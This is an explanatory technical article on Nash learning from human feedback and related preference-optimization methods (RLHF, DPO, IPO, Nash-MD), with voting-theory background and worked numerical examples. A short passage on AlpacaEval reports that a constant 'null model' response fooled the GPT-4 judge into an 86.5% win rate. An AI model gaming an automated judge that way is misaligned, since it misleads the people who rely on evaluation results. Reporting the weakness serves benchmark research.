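# Nash learning from human feedback and self-play preference optimization

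## Pairwise preferences, single scores and the preference game

Nash learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between pairs of answers. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the winning kind of answer more likely. The usual approach first turns the comparisons into a numerical score for every answer, then trains the model to score highly. The methods in this family skip the score. They treat the comparison probabilities as payoffs in a game between two players who each submit answers, and search for a way of answering that no opponent beats more than half the time. Most use self-play, in which the model supplies the answers for both players. Two separate algorithms of this kind, both from 2024, are called "self-play preference optimization".

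### The standard pipeline

Learning from comparisons predates the chatbots that made it famous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces it to work that two groups published independently in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) appeared roughly ten years later. For language models, RLHF has three stages.

In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to produce the reference policy, written μ. A policy π is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

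In the second stage the model produces pairs of responses, annotators choose between them, and developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number r(x, y). What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that y beats y' depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

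Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting r means minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the other.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

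The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what developers fitted it on, and because the policy otherwise tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

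Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to fold the second and third stages into one. The method goes by DPO. It starts from the fact that the third-stage problem has an exact solution:

πᵣ(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But one can solve the equation for the score instead, which gives r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

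L(π) = − average of log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x) ) )

Minimizing the DPO loss is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the current policy still orders wrongly. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still uses the log-ratio between π and μ as a score, and its loss still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Several of the game-based algorithms reuse the same cancellation.

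### When no score fits

Suppose response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Any score r would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The same contradiction arises under any rule that gives the higher-scoring response more than half the wins, so replacing the logistic function does not help.

Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have such circular preferences, but a group can have them even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a group splits into three equal camps that rank the options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two thirds of its members prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

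Developers can still rank responses by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that, with unlimited data and a free score r(y) for every response y, the model ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted average rises with r(y), so responses with higher actual averages get higher scores.

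An example with three responses shows what this does. Let

P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6

(These numbers are a little more circular than any population of consistent rankers could produce. A person with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements, so the three probabilities could not sum to more than 2, and here they sum to 2.1. They could come from a learned preference model, or from annotators who are themselves inconsistent.)

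If the data contain each pair equally often, A wins 60% of the time on average against the other two, while B and C each win 45%. The fit therefore gives B and C equal scores and A a score about 0.41 higher. These scores predict that A beats each of the others 60% of the time and that B and C are even. All three predictions are wrong, and the one for A against C is in the wrong direction, because C beats A 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference for A. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A about 97% of the time, and a policy that always answers C beats it about 59% of the time.

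Choosing A is defensible because it has the best record against an opponent picked at random. Halpern and colleagues also point out that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which a developer may well want. But the ranking depends on the mix of responses that annotators happened to see, even when their preferences stay the same. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and 10% each are B and C, the same calculation puts C first. If 60% are C and 20% each are A and B, it puts B first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use this dependence as one of their main arguments for learning a preference model, which takes both responses as input and so doesn't need an implicit average opponent.

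### The preference game

Keep the comparison probabilities as they are, then, and extend them from responses to policies. The win rate P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π', averaged over prompts. Now let two players each choose a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The policy to aim for is the one whose worst result is best:

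π★ = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π')

This solution has a long history in voting theory under other names. It always exists, at least when the set of responses is finite. The win rate is linear in each player's probabilities, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee a win rate of at least v and the second can keep the first from exceeding it. The second player can therefore guarantee a win rate of 1 − v. Because the game is symmetric, the two guarantees must be equal, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. This means π★ wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can guarantee a higher win rate, since any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. When both players use π★, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

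In the example's equilibrium, A has probability 1/3, B has probability 1/6 and C has probability 1/2. The last column below shows the check.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over the other two | Against the equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For A the sum is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the sums for B and C are also 0.5. Since no single response beats the mixture more than half the time, no blend of responses does either. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's margin over B is the largest (0.3 above one half), so C gets the largest weight. B loses to A four times out of five but keeps a sixth of the probability because it is the only response that beats C.

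If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to always give that response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, that is the response with the highest score, so the game changes the result only where the score was misleading. When annotators split evenly between two responses, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same response and leaves half of the annotators unhappy.

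Most of the practical methods therefore add the KL penalty from RLHF. The regularized game subtracts τ · KL(π ‖ μ) from each player's payoff, which penalizes moving away from the reference policy μ. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Its guarantee is weaker, because the equilibrium policy can lose to a policy further from μ, but its win rate falls below one half by at most τ times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from μ.

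### Self-play, regret and convergence

With three responses one can solve the game by hand or with a linear program. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so the methods approach the equilibrium step by step. In self-play the current policy πₜ generates several responses to a prompt, an annotator compares them with each other, and an update makes the winners more likely. The textbook update is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge:

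πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ πₜ) )

Each update multiplies every response's probability by a factor that depends on its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size η controls how much one update changes the probabilities. In the example, with η = 1 and all three responses starting at one third, A has a win rate of about 0.57 and the others about 0.47. The first update raises A to 35.6% and lowers the other two to 32.2% each.

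The usual measure of such a procedure is regret. After T rounds, regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have won against the same opponents and what the learner won. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge is no-regret because, with N responses and a suitable η, its regret stays below √(T ln N / 2).

In self-play, low regret leads straight to the equilibrium. The policy always wins exactly half against itself, so the learner's total after T rounds is T/2. A fixed rival π that faced the same sequence would have collected T times its win rate against π̄, the equal mixture of all T policies. Therefore

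P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + regret / T, for every rival π

With three responses and 1,000 rounds, the bound means that no rival beats the average policy more than about 52.3% of the time. Earlier work ran two learners against each other to get this kind of guarantee. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one learner is enough, because two identical learners with the same starting point would, by symmetry, make the same moves.

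The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. For a policy π, it is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against π minus the lowest win rate π can have against any rival. In this game, that equals twice the best rival's win rate minus one. Always answering A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats A 60% of the time. The uniform policy has a gap of about 0.13, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero. The average policy's gap is at most twice the regret divided by T.

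These results concern the average policy π̄, which is awkward to use with language models. Using π̄ means keeping every version of the model from training and picking one at random for each response, since averaging the networks' weights does not average their output distributions. Developers instead release the last version, πT. A guarantee for the average policy (average-iterate convergence) does not extend to the last one, which in a cyclic game may keep circling the equilibrium without converging. A guarantee for the last policy is called last-iterate convergence, and much of the theory after 2023 aims to achieve it.

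### AlpacaEval 2.0

Computing the duality gap of a real language model would require finding its best opponent, so papers mostly report benchmarks. The most common one in this literature is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 fairly simple instructions. The model under test answers each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. According to the package documentation, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the software shuffles the order of the two answers and computes a graded preference from the judge's token probabilities instead of a yes or no. The win rate is the average of these preferences over the instructions, and the baseline scores 50% by construction.

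AlpacaEval measures a policy's win rate against a single baseline, whereas an equilibrium policy is guaranteed a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent. In the three-response example, if the baseline always answered B, a policy that always answered A would score 80% and the equilibrium policy only 50%. So a higher AlpacaEval score does not by itself show that a policy has come closer to equilibrium.

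The raw win rate also rewards length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred had the two answers been equally long. For each model it fits

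P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + ψ · γₓ )

where θ stands for the model's general quality, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled or LC win rate. The same test of concise and detailed answers now moved the baseline only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

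Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That figure may overstate how well the benchmark matches Chatbot Arena when models are close in quality. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 0.91 for 20 top models, although LMSYS was presenting a rival benchmark. Dubois and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same ranking of five models, which somewhat eases the concern that the judge favors its own style.

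A model can still fool the judge completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same fixed text to every instruction and reaches an LC win rate of 86.5%. Training on comparisons is unlikely to produce that text, but it may well produce milder habits that a GPT-4 judge rates higher than people do. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, and its scores can't be compared with results from a newer judge.

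## The minimax winner before language models (1965 to 2023)

Voting theorists studied the equilibrium of the preference game long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 to handle cyclic majorities. The American decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. In an election, the equilibrium is a lottery, a set of probabilities for drawing the winner, and voting theorists now call it a maximal lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, count economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists among those who have since rediscovered it or a variant of it, which helps explain why it has so many names.

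### Maximal lotteries

Let M(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. In the notation of the preference game, M(x, y) = 2P(x ≻ y) − 1. A lottery p is maximal if

sum over x of p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0, for every option y

This is the equilibrium condition of the preference game, written with margins instead of win rates.

Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 99% one. Fishburn allowed other transformations too, such as cubing the margins. In the earlier A–B–C example, the margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the equilibrium gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2. With signs alone, each gets 1/3. With cubed margins, A gets 22%, B 3% and C 75%. The language-model papers use the margins untransformed.

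There is almost always only one maximal lottery, and an odd number of voters guarantees it. The lottery gives all the probability to one option exactly when that option is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. Even without a Condorcet winner, the lottery tends to give only a few options any probability. In Brandt and Seedig's earlier simulations, with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning. The definition does not require each voter to have a consistent ranking, so it also covers preference models whose probabilities could not come from any population of voters with consistent rankings.

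The more common cycles are, the more often the lottery differs from simply picking the Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread in elections. But in simulations with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of politics, the share of cases with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty. A language model chooses among far more than fifty possible answers, so the election evidence is only mildly reassuring.

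### Merging voters and copying options

The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is that no other rule has both of two consistency properties.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each accept the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. For a developer, this means that pooling two preference datasets that agree on an answer cannot overturn it. Kreweras's sign-only version lacks this property. Suppose one group prefers a to b by 30 points, b to c by 10 and c to a by 10. A second group of the same size has the opposite cycle, preferring b to a by 10 points, c to b by 30 and a to c by 30. The sign-only version gives each option a probability of one third in both groups. Yet in the merged group a beats both b and c by 10 points, so a wins outright. With the actual margins, the two groups choose different lotteries, so this example does not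 violate population-consistency.

Composition-consistency concerns near-copies of an option. If annotators treat C and a close paraphrase C′ identically in every comparison with A and B, adding C′ must leave the probabilities of A and B at 1/3 and 1/6. C and C′ must divide the remaining 1/2 as they would if they were the only two options. In a maximal lottery, the more popular wording therefore gets the whole 1/2.

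Almost every answer a language model can give has many near-copies, and these can change which answer has the highest average win rate. In the A–B–C example, adding copies of A changes the mix of responses enough to put C first.

Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no non-random rule can be population-consistent and always elect the Condorcet winner. The Borda score, for example, is population-consistent but can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries have both properties, and Brandl and colleagues present their theorem as one way to settle an argument between Borda and Condorcet that dates from the 18th century.

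The original proof treats the electorate as a set of fractions and assumes an infinite supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026). They also report that other rules can qualify when the supply of options is finite, though their lotteries are still approximately maximal.

Population-consistency and composition-consistency do not make the outcome proportional. If 51% of voters prefer x to y, the minimax winner is x with certainty, and the other 49% lose every time. Swamy and colleagues recommend the minimax winner partly on the ground that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, which is true of a symmetric cycle but not of this case. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and takes that voter's favourite, would choose y 49% of the time. It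 is population-consistent but not composition-consistent.

Voters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under maximal lotteries, though not when a Condorcet winner exists. Random dictatorship is the only rule that removes this incentive and never chooses an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative.

### The Copeland winner

A simpler response to a cycle is to pick the option that beats the most others, known as the Copeland winner. Swamy and colleagues give an example with four options where this rule produces a tie. Annotators always prefer a to c, c to d, and d to a. They also always prefer both a and d to b, but split evenly between b and c. Options a and d therefore have two wins each, and choosing between them requires an arbitrary tie-break.

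The minimax winner assigns a, c and d a probability of one third each. This mixture ties with each of its members and beats b at least two thirds of the time. It includes c, even though c has fewer wins than a or d, because c is the only option that beats d.

Swamy and colleagues liken training on a reward model to choosing a Copeland winner. The analogy holds in their example because counting wins and averaging win rates give the same result when every comparison is unanimous or even. With intermediate probabilities the results can differ, and Halpern and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit follows the average win rate.

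Copying a response can also change the Copeland winner. In the A–B–C cycle, each response beats one other, so all three tie. If a copy of B is added, A beats two responses and wins outright, although no one's preferences have changed. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, raise this objection to both the Copeland and the Borda winner. It mattered to them because they were choosing among very large sets of policies, many of which may be identical.

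### Dueling bandits

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action and sees only its reward. Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced the dueling version in 2009 and developed it in a longer paper in 2012. Each round, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one won. The motivating case was web search, where an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and infer from the user's behaviour which method did better.

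Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues cited evidence that real ranking problems regularly lack one, and instead sought the equilibrium of the preference game, which they named the von Neumann winner. They also added context, such as information about the user, so that a policy maps each context to an action and two policies are compared by their average result over contexts. With prompts as contexts and responses as actions, this is the unregularized preference game.

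Their most direct algorithm uses two learners, an approach called sparring that Ailon and colleagues had suggested in 2014. One learner proposes action a and the other proposes b. The duel yields r = +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins; the first learner receives r as its reward and the second receives −r. Both run a no-regret bandit algorithm. With K actions and a set Π of candidate policies, the regret after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

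√( K · T · ln( |Π| / δ ) )

and the average of one learner's policies is an approximate von Neumann winner. The number of policies enters only through its logarithm, so the amount of data needed grows slowly. Computation is another matter. The algorithm's time and memory grow in direct proportion to the number of policies.

Dudík and colleagues gave two more algorithms that avoid listing the policies, provided that a separate program can find the policy with the lowest loss for any given set of losses. For very large policy sets, the better of the two needs on the order of K⁸/ε⁴ calls to that program, where K is the number of actions, to find a policy that wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against any rival. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹² calls, ignoring constants, and the result may be a mixture of that many policies. These are worst-case bounds, but for a language model K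 would be the number of possible responses, which is far larger than ten.

A neural network removes the need for a list, since its weights represent one policy and training adjusts them directly. But two networks have to learn against each other. Each faces an opponent that changes during training, and the theory behind sparring no longer applies. Swamy and colleagues compare this setup to adversarial training, which is notoriously unstable, and add that holding two large models in memory may be difficult. They suggest that these problems explain why dueling methods have seen limited practical use.

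### From single choices to a Markov game

Dueling bandit problems involve one choice per round, whereas reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of choices. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) extended the von Neumann winner to sequences by reducing the problem to a Markov game, in which the players' actions move an environment from state to state.

The construction puts each of two players in its own independent copy of the original environment. At the end, the first player receives the probability that an annotator prefers its whole trajectory to the other's, and the second receives one minus that probability. Each player may use only what has happened in its own copy. Without that restriction, a player could adapt its moves to its opponent's, and that policy would be useless when deployed alone. Wang and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium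 of this restricted game, both players' policies are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

The reduction makes existing algorithms available. If preferences depend only on the final state, two copies of a no-regret algorithm built for adversarially chosen rewards are enough. After each episode, the annotator compares the two final states, and the winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the losing copy 0. If each copy's regret grows no faster than β√N over N episodes, 16β²/ε² episodes bring the duality gap down to ε. When preferences depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues instead adapt a method that maintains a set of plausible models of the environment and plans optimistically over that set.

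Text generation fits the final-state case, because the state is the text so far and the final state contains the entire response. But for learners that store a table of states, β grows with the number of states, and every possible partial text is a state. The method also needs two learners, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the problem could be reduced to one with a single player.

### IPO: a fixed opponent

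Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided the second learner by fixing the opponent in advance. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), addresses a weakness in DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average log-odds of winning, log( P / (1 − P) ), minus the KL penalty. The log-odds grow without bound as P approaches 1. In a dataset that contains most pairs only once, almost every pair looks like a certain win, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from μ, and the penalty stops restraining it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the same weakness to DPO's lack of a separate reward model, since fitting one had regularized the policy in RLHF.

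IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Writing ν for the fixed opponent, the objective is to maximize

P(π ≻ ν) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

The exact solution has the same form as in standard RLHF, with the win rate against ν in place of the reward:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ ν) / τ )

To reach it without estimating any win rates, Azar and colleagues derived a squared loss on pairs of responses drawn from ν:

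L(π) = average of ( log( π(y⁺) / μ(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / μ(y⁻) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

The winner's log-ratio should exceed the loser's by 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, and the loss rises if the policy overshoots it. This constant target gives the exact solution above without assuming a Bradley–Terry score. For a pair y and y′ in a fixed order, the target is +1/(2τ) when y wins and −1/(2τ) when it loses, so its average is ( P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ) / τ. Because both responses come independently from ν, the least-squares fit averages over y′, which gives each response a log-ratio of P(y ≻ ν)/τ plus a constant.

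The argument does assume a particular opponent, ν. IPO finds the best regularized reply to that opponent, but the same reply can lose to another. In the A–B–C cycle with ν and μ both uniform, setting τ = 0.1 gives A 58% of the probability and B and C 21% each. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.02 raises A's share to 98.7%, and a rival that always answers C then wins about 60% of the time.

Using the equilibrium policy as the opponent does not help, because every response wins exactly half the time against it. IPO therefore scores all responses equally and returns μ unchanged.

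IPO therefore drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still implicitly compares each response with an average opponent. With a uniform μ and unlimited data, it ranks responses in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit to the same comparisons, since both follow the average win rate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any ν fixed in advance, some preferences make IPO fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

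This can happen without any cycle. Suppose x beats y and z 51% of the time each, and y beats z 90% of the time. The equilibrium is to always answer x, but against a uniform opponent y has a win rate of 63% and x only 51%, so IPO favours y. Some choice of ν would rank x first, but finding it requires knowing something about the preferences. Chen and colleagues also identify a class of preferences, which includes every Bradley–Terry model, where IPO gets the order right for any ν. In this class, responses have a consistent ranking, and each response beats one ranked far below it at least as often as one ranked just below it.

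An obvious fix is to keep updating ν to match the current policy, as online versions of IPO began to do in 2024. That alone does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences are cyclic and updates are too large, the policy can keep oscillating.

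## Nash learning from human feedback and Nash-MD (December 2023)

Two months after IPO, its seven authors and eleven colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, posted the paper that named Nash learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues replaced IPO's fixed opponent with one that changes along with the policy. They also proved that the last policy in the sequence approaches an equilibrium, so nobody has to store and average the earlier ones. They added three things to the earlier work on von Neumann winners: the KL penalty, an algorithm called Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"), and a trial on a language model.

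Nash Learning from Human Feedback keeps the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF, trains a preference model instead of a reward model, and then searches for the preference model's Nash equilibrium.

### Three arguments for a preference model

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model can represent more than a reward model can, that its equilibrium suits a divided population better, and that it depends less on which responses annotators compared.

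Cycles are the most obvious support for the claim about representation, but the paper also gives an example without them. Three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃, and these scores predict every comparison exactly. If a constraint forces the policy to give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂, the highest average score comes from mixing only those two, which scores 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always answering y₃. Yet y₃ beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The two measures favor different policies because a larger lead in score always raises the average score, but it can barely raise the win rate of a response that already wins nine times in ten. The difference is tiny here, and it concerns the objective more than the model, since one could fit Bradley–Terry scores and still maximize the win rate they predict.

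Policies can also form a cycle even when responses do not. Number the responses 1 to 9 and let the higher number always win. A policy that picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9 beats one that picks evenly among 1, 6 and 8 in five cases out of nine. By the same margin, the second policy beats a third that picks evenly among 3, 5 and 7, and the third beats the first. So even when the responses are ordered, no single score per policy can predict which of any two policies will win more often.

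Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, the preference model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time at its best and the reward model about 76%. This modest gain need not come from the preference model's ability to represent cycles, since a network that reads both summaries together may simply compare them better.

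The argument about diversity rests on three groups of annotators. Group 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each, so overall

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4, P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

The equilibrium of the unpenalized game gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ the remaining 1/3 − ε. If the data contain each pair equally often, a reward model ranks the responses by their average win rates against the other two, which are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. When ε goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, a policy that simply maximizes the reward therefore switches from always answering y₂ to always answering y₁, while the equilibrium barely changes.

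This comparison omits RLHF's usual KL penalty. With the penalty included (ε = 0.01, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1), RLHF gives the three responses about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the jump disappears. The equilibrium probabilities do not follow the sizes of the groups. With ε = 0.1, group 1 shrinks to 23% of the population and the other two grow to 38% each, but the equilibrium gives 38% to y₂, group 1's favourite, and only 23% to y₃, group 3's favourite. In a three-way cycle, the probability of y₃ depends on the margin between y₁ and y₂, and only group 1 has a view on that pair. The equilibrium spreads its probability here because the preferences are cyclic. Disagreement alone would not be enough, since in the earlier case a 51% majority wins every time.

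The last argument is that a preference model is less sensitive than a reward model to how responses are sampled. Training a preference model is ordinary supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction for any pair is the true share of annotators who prefer the first response, however often that pair appeared. Munos and colleagues prove that the dependence on sampling in the A–B–C example is general for reward models: whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, some other mix of the same responses would have led to different score differences. A developer who alternates between training the policy and collecting comparisons of its new responses therefore needs to refit the reward model each time the responses change, but can simply continue training a preference model on the new data.

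That holds in the ideal case. Munos and colleagues concede that with limited data a preference model is accurate only where it has seen enough examples, so it too depends on the sampling. They expect this dependence to be much weaker, but they did not measure how accurate either kind of model remains when the responses shift. Their theory doesn't address the problem either because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, it assumes a known preference model. The equilibrium it describes is therefore that of the supplied model, including its errors.

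### The regularized game

The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from μ to exploit those errors. Munos and colleagues write the regularized preference as

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ)

The first player receives this amount and the second receives one minus it. Each player's payoff falls with its own distance from μ and rises with its opponent's. The rise doesn't affect which policy a player should choose, because it depends only on the opponent, but it keeps the payoffs summing to one. The game stays symmetric, so its value is still 1/2.

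The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The original game can have many equilibria because the win rate is linear in each player's probabilities. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the KL term makes the payoff strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. Suppose two policies π₁ and π₂ were both equilibria. Against π₂, no policy can get more than 1/2, and π₂ itself gets exactly 1/2. But π₁ gets at least 1/2 against any policy, so it would be another best reply to π₂. A strictly concave function has only one maximum, so π₁ = π₂. Munos and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument, which compares the gradients of the payoffs at two candidate equilibria. The win-rate terms cancel, leaving −τ times a sum of KL divergences, which is zero only if the candidates coincide.

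Since the equilibrium π* is the best reply to itself, IPO's exact solution with π* as the opponent gives a formula that π* must satisfy, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use as the target of their own algorithm:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ )

Economists call such a policy a quantal response equilibrium, following McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). It gives better responses more probability but still gives some to every response that μ can produce.

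In the A–B–C example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.5, the formula gives A 37.7%, B 30.3% and C 32.0%. This is close to uniform, and a rival that always answers A beats it 56% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.05 gives about 41% A, 16% B and 42% C, and no rival beats this mix more than 50.8% of the time. The original game's equilibrium is one third A, one sixth B and one half C.

### The Nash-MD update

The formula has π* on both sides, so it doesn't give the equilibrium directly. Nash-MD approaches it in steps, each with two parts. The first part forms a geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy:

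π^μ(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

Apart from a constant, the log-probability under π^μ is a weighted average of the log-probabilities under π and μ, with the powers 1 − ητ and ητ as weights. This pulls the policy slightly back toward μ, and a larger penalty τ or step size η pulls it further.

The second part chooses the next policy to do well against the mixture without moving far from it, by maximizing

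η · P(π_next ≻ π^μ) − KL(π_next ‖ π^μ)

This has the form of IPO's objective, with the mixture as both the opponent and the reference policy, so the exact solution is

π_next(y) ∝ π^μ(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π^μ) )

Nash-MD is a Hedge update that starts from the mixture instead of the current policy π and also uses the mixture as its opponent. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game starts from the same mixture but uses π as the opponent.

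Here is one step of Nash-MD on the A–B–C example, with η = 1 and τ = 0.5. The starting policy gives A 60% and B and C 20% each. Since μ is uniform and ητ = 0.5, each mixture weight is proportional to the square root of the current probability.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy π | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mixture π^μ | 0.464 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 0.554 | 0.414 | 0.493 |
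| Next policy | 0.489 | 0.246 | 0.266 |
| Regularized equilibrium π* | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.320 |

The pull toward μ causes most of the change, lowering A from 60% to 46%. The win rates then raise A to 49%, because it still does best against the mixture. They also separate B from C, which had been equal. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy falls from 0.101 to 0.025 in this step.

### The convergence proof

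Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π) + 2η²

The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from an error that depends on the step size. The proof combines two inequalities. One comes from the definition of the mixture, after a bound on its normalizing constant:

KL(π* ‖ π^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π) + ητ · ( KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π^μ ‖ μ) )

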